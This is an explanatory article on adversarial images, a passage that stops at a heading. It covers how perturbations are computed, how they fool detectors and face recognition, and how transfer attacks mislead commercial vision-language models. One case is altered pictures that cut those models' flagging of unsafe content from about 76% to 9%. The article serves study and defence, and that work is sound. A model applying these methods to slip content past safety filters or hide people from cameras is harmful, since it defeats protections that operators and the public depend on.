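# Adversarial images: how altered pictures, patterns and clothing fool machine vision, and whether they hide people and objects from surveillance

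## What is an adversarial image?

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered so that a computer-vision system misidentifies what it shows, while a person still recognizes it correctly. Researchers use the wider term *adversarial example* for any input of this kind, including sound, text and computer files. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and added to each one a faint pattern computed for that photograph. People could hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals, but AlexNet labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 such pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary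 image file.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than computed patterns do. In the same paper, a classifier still identified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when random noise had made them hardly readable. Computed patterns about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

### Pictures as numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and the common 8-bit format stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels square, a usual size for recognition networks, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers, x. An attacker adds another list of the same length, the *perturbation* δ, to produce the altered picture x + δ. Any sum below 0 or above 255 is changed to the nearest permitted value, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as clipping.

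A *classifier* is a function that turns such a list into a score for each of a fixed set of classes. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) gives ResNet-50 as a popular example, with fifty layers of calculation and classes for 1,000 kinds of object. The class with the highest score is the answer, and its score is the *confidence*. Confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) show a picture that a model scores as "pig" at 91%. Adding a computed pattern, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, makes the model score the picture as "airliner" at 99%.

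The scores depend on the model's *parameters*, millions of numbers set during training. The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the model is on a given picture, and it gets smaller as the correct label's score rises. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

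An attacker can apply the same calculation to the picture by holding the parameters fixed and taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. This gives a list of which values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss. Most attacks start from that list.

### The size of a change

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial image by treating the human viewer as a second classifier. The machine must classify the original and the altered picture differently, the human must classify them the same way, and the two pictures must look similar to the human. These conditions rule out trivial cases, such as replacing a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner. Nobody has an exact formula for how similar two pictures look to a person, so researchers instead limit how much the pixel values can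 change and hope that this limit, the *budget* ε, tracks what people see.

Two measures of size dominate:

- **L∞** is the largest change to any single colour value. If three values change by 8, −8 and 3, the L∞ size is 8.
- **L2** is the overall length of the change: square every entry, add the squares, take the square root. For the same three values it is √(64 + 64 + 9), or about 11.7.

L∞ and L2 can rank changes in opposite order. Shifting all 150,528 values of a picture by 8 gives a change with an L∞ size of only 8 but an L2 size of about 3,100. Changing one value from 0 to 255 gives a size of 255 on both measures. A limit on L∞ size can therefore allow only the first change, while a limit on L2 size may well allow only the second.

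Papers usually rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so they quote L∞ budgets as fractions such as 8/255. That budget lets every value move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range, and the result tends to look like fine grain over the picture. The best-known adversarial image, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), used a smaller budget, corresponding to the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. This was enough to change the image's label from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reproduces the picture.

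Studies disagree on whether people notice changes of 8/255, though such changes are often called "imperceptible". *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) had 36 people compare originals and altered copies side by side and grade the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average grade stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and went above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers picked out most altered pictures from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who had been told to look for alterations flagged only 27.4% of the altered pictures at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

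The shape of the pattern, which the budget does not control, probably explains part of the disagreement. In the 2026 paper, ten people also picked the most altered-looking half of a set of pictures made by four attacks, all at a budget of 16. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from another. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) puts the threshold of visibility, judged by eye, at an L∞ size of about 15 for a perturbation spread evenly over the picture and about 100 for one produced by a different method. *RAID* (2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids the word "imperceptible" for its own images, even at 8/255. That caution seems right, because at 8/255 a person can still tell at a glance what the picture shows but may also notice something odd about it.

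### Kinds of attack

A *targeted* attack aims for one particular wrong answer, as with the ostriches, while an *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) prefer "error-specific" and "error-generic", because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or service, but the shorter terms remain more common.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by NIST, the US standards institute, define a *white-box* attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. For images, access to the parameters matters most because it lets the attacker compute the gradient directly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but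 may be able to submit pictures and see the outputs. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a *surrogate*, a different model they have access to, and rely on *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to work on another. White-box results describe the worst case. A person facing someone else's camera is normally limited to black-box attacks, although Biggio and Roli note that even this attacker knows what the system is for, roughly what sort of pictures its makers trained it on, and that its inputs are pixels.

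A *digital* attack edits the image file after the camera has taken it, so the attacker controls every colour value. A *physical* attack changes the scene before the camera records it. Lecture notes from MIT mention altered pictures that still fooled a model after being printed and photographed, and 3D-printed objects that fooled one from many angles. Vassilev and colleagues add printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a classifier of road signs. Physical attacks often drop the limit on pixel changes and use a *patch*, a plainly visible pattern confined to one area. People who want to escape surveillance can normally use only physical attacks, because they can change what they wear but can't edit the video file.

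All of these are *evasion* attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a model that has already been trained. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, before anyone uses the system. A *backdoor* attack combines both methods. The attacker plants a trigger during training and later gives the model an input that contains it.

### Three kinds of system

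"Fooling machine vision" can mean three quite different things, depending on what the system computes.

A classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. To fool it, some wrong class must outscore the right one.

An *object detector* finds objects in an image and returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each candidate. Its operator sets a *confidence threshold*, say 0.5, and the software discards any box that scores below it. To hide a person, an attack has to push the score of every box that would have covered him below the threshold, or change the box's class. When researchers test a detector, they also check the position of each box against a true box drawn by hand. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and commonly accept a result of 0.5 or more. For example, if the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is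 the same size but 25 pixels to the side, they share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the overlap is 0.6. At 50 pixels to the side, the overlap drops to 0.33 and the box counts as a mistake, even though it covers half of the true box.

*Face recognition* has to handle new faces without retraining the model, so it doesn't use a fixed list of classes. Instead, the model converts a face to an *embedding*, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Embeddings of the same person are close together, and those of different people are far apart. The software measures the distance between the new embedding and a stored one, and reports a match if the distance is below a set threshold. To avoid recognition, a person needs a distance above the threshold to his own stored photograph. Impersonating someone else is harder and requires a distance below the threshold to that person's photograph.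 The software has to find a face before it can compare it, so a face-recognition system usually runs a detector first.

In all three cases the attack changes only the software's output. The camera still records the scene, so a guard watching the screen or an investigator playing back the recording a month later can see a man in a brightly patterned jumper.

### Measuring success

The *attack success rate* is the share of test images or frames in which the attack achieves its stated aim. Papers on detectors often report *average precision* (AP) instead, which scores the detector and not the attack, so that a lower figure means a stronger attack. A small invented example shows how the two come apart. Four people, A to D, wear a printed pattern. Without it the detector finds all four and makes no mistakes, an AP of 100%. With it the detector returns these boxes:

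| Confidence | What the box covers | Correct boxes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | person A | 1 of 1 |
| 0.80 | person B | 2 of 2 |
| 0.60 | an empty patch of wall | 2 of 3 |
| 0.40 | person C | 3 of 4 |
| no box | person D | |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5 the system misses C and D, so the attack success rate is 2 out of 4, or 50%. To get the AP, go down the list and note the share of correct boxes each time the detector finds another person: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. D, whom it never finds, counts as 0. The average over the four people is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. (Benchmarks differ a little in how they do the averaging.)

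The same set of boxes gives a success rate of 50% and a 31-point drop in AP, and no formula converts one figure into the other. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the system report C as well, which cuts the success rate to 25%. Raising it to 0.9 leaves only A detected, which lifts the success rate to 75%. The AP stays at 69% because it is calculated from the whole ranked list. Removing the false box on the wall would raise the AP to 75%, though the same people would be hidden. Readers therefore can't tell from a drop in AP alone how many people disappeared, and they need the threshold to interpret a success rate.

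### Where the idea came from

The first targets were spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues trace the theory back to 1988, but Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek, studied filters that gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could get past such a filter by misspelling the few words that most strongly marked the message as spam and adding some harmless ones, while keeping the message readable.

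More complicated, nonlinear models can be fooled too, although researchers hoped for some years that they would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on one such model, a detector of malicious PDF files, succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, but they had in effect designed the attack for simpler models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, followed the gradient of the model itself and evaded nonlinear PDF detectors, including neural networks, without altering the training data. They also tried the method on handwritten digits. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes one of the resulting images, which any person reads as a 3 but the attacked model classifies as a 7.

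Szegedy and colleagues made the same finding that year while pursuing a different question. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to understand what image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

Research on adversarial images began with two different problems. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident wrong answer within that limit, because an attack that only just succeeds fails as soon as the operator adjusts the threshold. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that they must be as faint as possible. Faint changes help show how unstable a model is, but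 a person trying to get past a camera has more use for a change that fools the model by a wide margin.

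## How is the perturbation computed?

The calculation normally starts from the gradient of a model whose parameters the attacker has, whether the attacker fixes the budget or looks for the smallest change that works. This section covers these white-box methods first because most black-box attacks reuse them.

### One step along the gradient

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda picture, needs only one gradient. Write L(x) for the loss on a picture x with its correct label, and g₁, g₂, … gₙ for the gradient, one number for each of the n colour values. If the change δ is small, the loss after the change is approximately

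L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible, but every δᵢ has to stay between −ε and ε. Each term involves a single colour value, so the attacker can maximize the terms separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where it is negative the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. The altered picture is therefore

x + ε·sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient and "sign" turns each of its entries into +1 or −1. Every colour value moves by the full ε, whether its influence on the loss is large or small. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker takes the gradient of the loss for that label and subtracts instead of adding. With a limit on L2 size, the best change follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length.

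A linear model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values of a picture by a weight, adds up the products and labels the picture "person" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, colour values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 1/255. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 1/255 from each value with a positive weight and adds 1/255 to each value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.001/255, or about 0.000004. Together they lower it by about 0.59, so a picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.09, and the model no longer labels it "person".

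Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each colour value goes up or down, the score typically moves by one value's contribution times the square root of 150,528 (about 388). That comes to 0.0015, about 1/388 of the computed change's effect. The gap widens with the number of colour values, because the computed effect grows in proportion to that number and the random effect only in proportion to its square root. In a picture 32 pixels square, with 3,072 colour values and the same weights, the computed change moves the score by only 0.012, about 55 times as much as a random one.

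FGSM approximates a neural network as linear near the original picture. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That would be a very large change to a photograph, but nearly every pixel in these digits is either black or white, so people can still read them easily. A linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong. The formula is exact for a linear model, so no other change within the same limit could have caused more errors. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

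*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that Kurakin and colleagues tested single-step attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured error rates of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. The larger budgets barely helped, probably because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting picture, and a long step can overshoot the region where the loss was rising.

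### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues therefore replaced the single step with a series of small ones, and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this procedure under its name from optimization theory, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), and started it from random points. It works as follows:

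1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the *projection*. Clip anything below 0 or above 255 as well.
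5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α·sign(∇L(x(t)))]

If a colour value is 100, ε is 8 and α is 2, the permitted range is 92 to 108. A random start might put the value at 103. If the gradient is then positive three times in a row, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If other pixels have meanwhile changed so much that the gradient here turns negative, the next step takes the value back to 106, a kind of correction that FGSM can't make.

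Mądry and colleagues used these settings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. FGSM reduced that to 56.1%, PGD with seven steps to 50.0%, and PGD with twenty steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

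PGD could miss a much better perturbation elsewhere within the budget. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues took five pictures each from CIFAR-10 and a collection of handwritten digits, and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each picture. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the final losses for any one picture were close together. The perturbations were about as different from one another as random points within the budget. So there seem to be many adversarial examples around a picture, all about equally bad for the model. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much stronger ones, though they accepted that isolated stronger ones might exist. Researchers now commonly test defences with PGD or with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes refined versions of PGD.

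### The smallest change that works

PGD shows whether an attack succeeds within a given budget, but not how small a budget would have been enough. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, chose a wrong label t in advance and searched for the smallest change that produces it. Their attack minimizes

‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, f measures how far the altered picture still is from getting the label t, and c sets the balance between the two. Szegedy and colleagues had minimized a similar sum, with the ordinary loss in place of f.

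Carlini and Wagner based f on the *logits*, the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them into confidences that add up to 1. Their f is the highest logit among all other classes minus the logit of t. If the logits are 9 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "airliner", and the attacker wants "dog", then f is 9 − 7 = 2. It reaches 0 when the logits for "dog" and "cat" are equal. A further setting, κ, makes the search continue until the logit of t exceeds all the others by a chosen margin.

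Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f. The worst, the ordinary training loss, needed changes about three times as large as the best. The gradient of the training loss is almost zero at a picture that the network classifies confidently, and grows steeply as the picture approaches the wrong class. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on.

Even with a good f, the attacker has to search for a suitable c. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged. If c is too large, the search reaches the wrong label but changes the picture more than necessary. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. In their comparison, Carlini and Wagner narrowed c down over 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each.

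The result also has to be a valid picture, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the colour value stays in range whatever w is. They avoided clipping out-of-range values because that can leave the search stuck. At the end they rounded every value to one of the 256 levels of an image file. Rounding sometimes stopped a very faint perturbation from working, so they then adjusted individual values until the attack worked again.

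They compared the attack with its predecessors on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 classes. For FGSM and the version with repeated small steps, they looked for the smallest ε that worked on each photograph. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average L∞ size of the successful changes on the 0–255 scale.

| Aim | FGSM | Repeated small steps | Carlini and Wagner |
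|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 1.0 | 100%, 1.0 |
| A random wrong label | 2%, 16 | 99%, 2.6 | 100%, 1.5 |
| The hardest of 100 labels | 0% | 98%, 7.7 | 100%, 2.6 |

FGSM does better in the first row than in Kurakin's test, probably because Carlini and Wagner could choose a different ε for each photograph. It is nearly useless for producing a chosen label. Repeated small steps succeed almost as often as the Carlini and Wagner attack and run about ten times faster, so the slower attack is mainly useful for finding out how small the change can be. Carlini and Wagner also built a version that measures the change by the number of altered pixels. On average, it needed to change 48 of a photograph's 89,401 pixels to get any wrong label, and 410 to get a randomly chosen one.

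### One pattern for many pictures

All these methods compute a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, showed that an attacker can compute one pattern in advance that fools a classifier when added to almost any picture.

The attacker goes through a set of training pictures one at a time, building up a single pattern v that starts at zero. If adding v to a picture changes its label, the attacker moves on to the next. If not, the attacker looks for the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to v, and projects v back into the budget. To find the extra change, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear, takes the shortest step towards the nearest other class, and repeats until the label changes. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that several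 passes through the training pictures improve the pattern, and that the method can find quite different patterns for the same network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the *fooling ratio*, the share of pictures whose label changes, on 50,000 photographs. It was above 90% against some networks and close to 80% against VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, three widely used designs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that a pattern computed from only 2,000 photographs reached about 50%. The patterns have about 4% of the picture's magnitude, and people can often barely see them. Their inventors called them "quasi-imperceptible". The patterns also transfer well from one network to another.

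Universal perturbations are the digital attack most similar to a printed disguise. A person wearing a pattern can't recompute it for every frame of a video, so the same pattern has to work in all of them.

### Computing on a surrogate

An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can run any of these calculations on a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers to the target. The surrogate may be a public model or one the attacker trains. Carlini and Wagner note that earlier work had shown that black-box access to a model is enough to train a substitute for it. Papernot and colleagues did this by submitting pictures to the target, recording its outputs and training their own model on them.

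Liu and colleagues used several surrogates, an *ensemble*, and computed a perturbation that fools all of them and so is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces today's transfer attacks back to these two papers and lists the main improvements since. Attackers now resize, shift or blend the picture at random during the calculation, carry over momentum from earlier steps to keep the search steady, or target the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of its final scores. A wide margin also helps an attack transfer. Carlini and Wagner used κ to compute high-confidence errors on an ordinary network, and these transferred to a network with a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

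Transfer works because different models learn to rely on similar patterns, but it usually costs some strength. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss on their hardened CIFAR-10 network, using PGD with seven steps throughout:

| Where they computed the perturbation | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 87.3% |
| On the target itself | 50.0% |
| On a separately trained copy, also hardened | 64.2% |
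| On a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Attacks computed on a surrogate with the same design as the target kept more than half of their effect if the surrogate had also had the same kind of training, but almost none if its training was ordinary. Hardened networks are unusually difficult targets for transfer, however, and attacks transfer more easily from them to ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the altered digits computed on a hardened one, while the hardened network misclassified only 19.6% of those computed on the ordinary one.

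### Querying the target

An attacker who can submit pictures and see the model's outputs may not need a surrogate. If the target returns scores, the attacker can raise one colour value slightly, then lower it slightly, and estimate the slope for that value from the difference between the two scores. ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates slopes this way. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, a complete gradient would take 301,056 queries, two for each value, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Attackers therefore estimate slopes for only a sample of the values, or along a few random directions.

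Square Attack, from 2020, does not use the gradient. The attacker changes the colours in a randomly placed square, submits the picture, and keeps the change only if the scores move in the desired direction. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

Many systems return only a label, and a small change to the picture usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to measure. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, solved this with the *Boundary Attack*. The attacker starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original. In each round, the attacker makes a small random move, partly sideways and partly towards the original, submits the result, and keeps the move only if the model still gives a wrong answer. The picture follows the border between right and wrong answers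 until it is close to the original. The final changes are about as small as those made by attacks that use the gradient.

This method needs a very large number of queries, because each answer shows only which side of the border one small move ended on. Later attacks use fewer queries by searching for the direction in which the border is closest, but they still need many to measure distances. Locating the border in one direction to within a thousandth of the range takes about ten queries, because each query halves the remaining interval. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these measurements. To compare two directions, the attacker tries both at the same distance. If only one of them fools the model, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate the border exactly.

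An attacker can query a model many times when running it on their own computer, but a commercial service can charge for queries, limit them or notice thousands of nearly identical pictures. Someone walking past a security camera normally can't see the model's output, so they have to rely on transfer, where a pattern made to fool one model also fools another.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

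Much of the recent work on transfer concerns *vision-language models*, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions about pictures in words. Their makers don't publish the parameters, so the attacker needs a surrogate. This is usually CLIP, an open model that gives a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings. The attacker chooses a source picture, such as a butterfly, and a target picture, such as a person in bed surrounded by cats. The attacker then changes the butterfly picture, within the budget, until its CLIP embedding is close to that of the target picture. If the attack transfers, a commercial model given the altered butterfly picture describes a person asleep among cats, as GPT-5.4 and several others did in an example from Nie and colleagues.

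In early 2025 this seldom worked on commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) found that failed perturbations resembled uniform noise, with no recognizable detail from the target picture. Its new method, M-Attack, concentrated such detail in the important regions of the picture. The paper reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and also tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) shows cats that GPT-4V misidentified as dogs after an attack computed on Florence-2, an open model, but this was a preliminary test and the paper gives no success rate for it.

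By 2026, M-Attack did much worse on newer models. Nie and colleagues ran it against ten commercial models and got an average success rate of 36.2%, with 29.1% on GPT-5.4. Two other attacks published in 2025 succeeded only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, attributes the weakness of direct transfer to the wide gap between open surrogates and commercial models, and adds an ensemble and random transformations to overcome it.

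Nie and colleagues' own method, O-Attack, uses the same three versions of CLIP as M-Attack, but compares the pictures at several late layers of each surrogate and not only the last. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates during the calculation, and penalizes changes that work on one surrogate but not on the others. Its average success rate on the ten models was 77.1%. It reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and its lowest rate was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. On six of the models, the average fell from 81.4% with three surrogates to between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two. Each picture took about four minutes on a single graphics card.

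These figures are for a budget of 16/255, at which people notice alterations more often than at 8/255. Smaller budgets reduce success considerably, as the averages over six commercial models show:

| Budget | M-Attack | MPCAttack, the best earlier method | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 69.7% | 81.4% |

The definition of success matters as much as the budget. In Nie and colleagues' tests, each commercial model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a success. This is a generous standard, because the rating instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but missing details. After an attack meant to turn a motorboat into sheep in a field, several models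 described sheep in the back of a red vehicle, and some mentioned the name Yamaha, which was left over from the boat. Others called the picture surreal or digitally manipulated. These answers show that the attack had an effect, but also that the models could still recognize much of the original.

Success rates are far lower when the threshold for success is stricter, so a claim that an attack fools a commercial model "80% of the time" means little without the threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results on closed commercial models with the threshold raised to 0.8. Its attack succeeded in 17.7% to 54.3% of cases, depending on the model, and M-Attack succeeded in 2.1% to 22.4%. At 0.9, M-Attack's best result was 6.4%.

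Success also varies between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make small open models mistake one randomly chosen picture for another. At the larger budgets, the attack worked on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B in more than 45% of cases, but on Phi-3.5-Vision it worked in only around 2%, whatever the budget. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and another attack might work better on Phi. Nie and colleagues warn against applying the result for one version of a model to others in the same family. Most of these studies also use similar material. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), for example, tested its attack on 15 models using 1,000 source pictures from the same 2017 competition as Nie and colleagues, target pictures from the same public collection, and three versions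 of CLIP. This makes the studies easier to compare, but doesn't show how well the attacks work on other kinds of picture.

More reasoning by the target model didn't prevent the attack. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text the model generates before it answers. O-Attack succeeded in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% at high effort. They also asked models to flag pictures with violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of such pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7% before and 1.0% after. The models chose only between safe and unsafe, so these results don't depend on a generous threshold for similarity ratings.

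Nie and colleagues queried the commercial models only after they had finished computing the pictures. Not every attack on these models relies on transfer alone. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes two versions of an attack that takes its gradients only from surrogates. In one version, an open model's descriptions guide the calculation, and the attacker never queries the target. In the other, the target's own answers guide it, so the attacker needs repeated access. Like the other attacks on these models, both versions edit the image file directly, so no lens, lighting or printing ink alters the computed colour values before they reach the model.

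## Why do changes that people ignore fool a classifier?

None of the five main explanations is generally accepted. The proposed causes range from the network's arithmetic to the photographs it learns from, and several of the explanations can be true at once.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fooled because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed overfitting or extreme nonlinearity. In a linear model, tiny changes to every colour value add up to a large change in the score, as the earlier worked example showed. A deep network isn't linear overall, but its designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train.

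The best evidence for the linearity explanation is that FGSM works, since a single step along the gradient would achieve little if the loss curved sharply. Linearity also explains something that the nonlinearity of deep networks can't, which is why very simple models fail too, such as the linear classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. If a network were linear around a picture, the picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that moving in the FGSM direction crosses more borders than moving in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's assumption. That seems too strong, because neighbouring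 regions can have very similar formulas, and small changes would then still add up across the borders. A bigger problem is that linearity doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that those patterns really do help predict the label. It defines a *feature* as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is *robust* if some of that correlation survives the worst change an attacker can make within the budget, and *non-robust* if the attacker can cancel or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns both kinds.

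To test this, they trained networks on pictures whose labels looked wrong. They took an ordinary classifier and altered each training picture slightly, so that the classifier saw, for example, a dog as a cat. They then changed the picture's label to "cat". A person looking at the new collection would see thousands of mislabelled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels:

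| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because every dog in that version gets the same new label, say "cat". A network that learned to recognize dogs by their shape would then label ordinary dogs as cats, so the trained network's correct answers must come from the faint patterns that the attack added.

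A second experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network responded to the two almost identically. A new network trained on the changed pictures, without any adversarial training, classified ordinary pictures well and also resisted attacks to a useful degree. When they used an ordinary network to prepare the pictures instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

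In one of several replies to Ilyas and colleagues in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations also carry a little of the robust features of the new class, which could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. This can't explain the result with fixed labels, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature is too loose, because it includes a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that networks trained on such combinations would not have worked on ordinary photographs.

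Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious problem by constructing adversarial examples that don't use predictive patterns. A network trained on them doesn't become a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of parameters.

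It is also unclear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone.

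### Errors close to every picture

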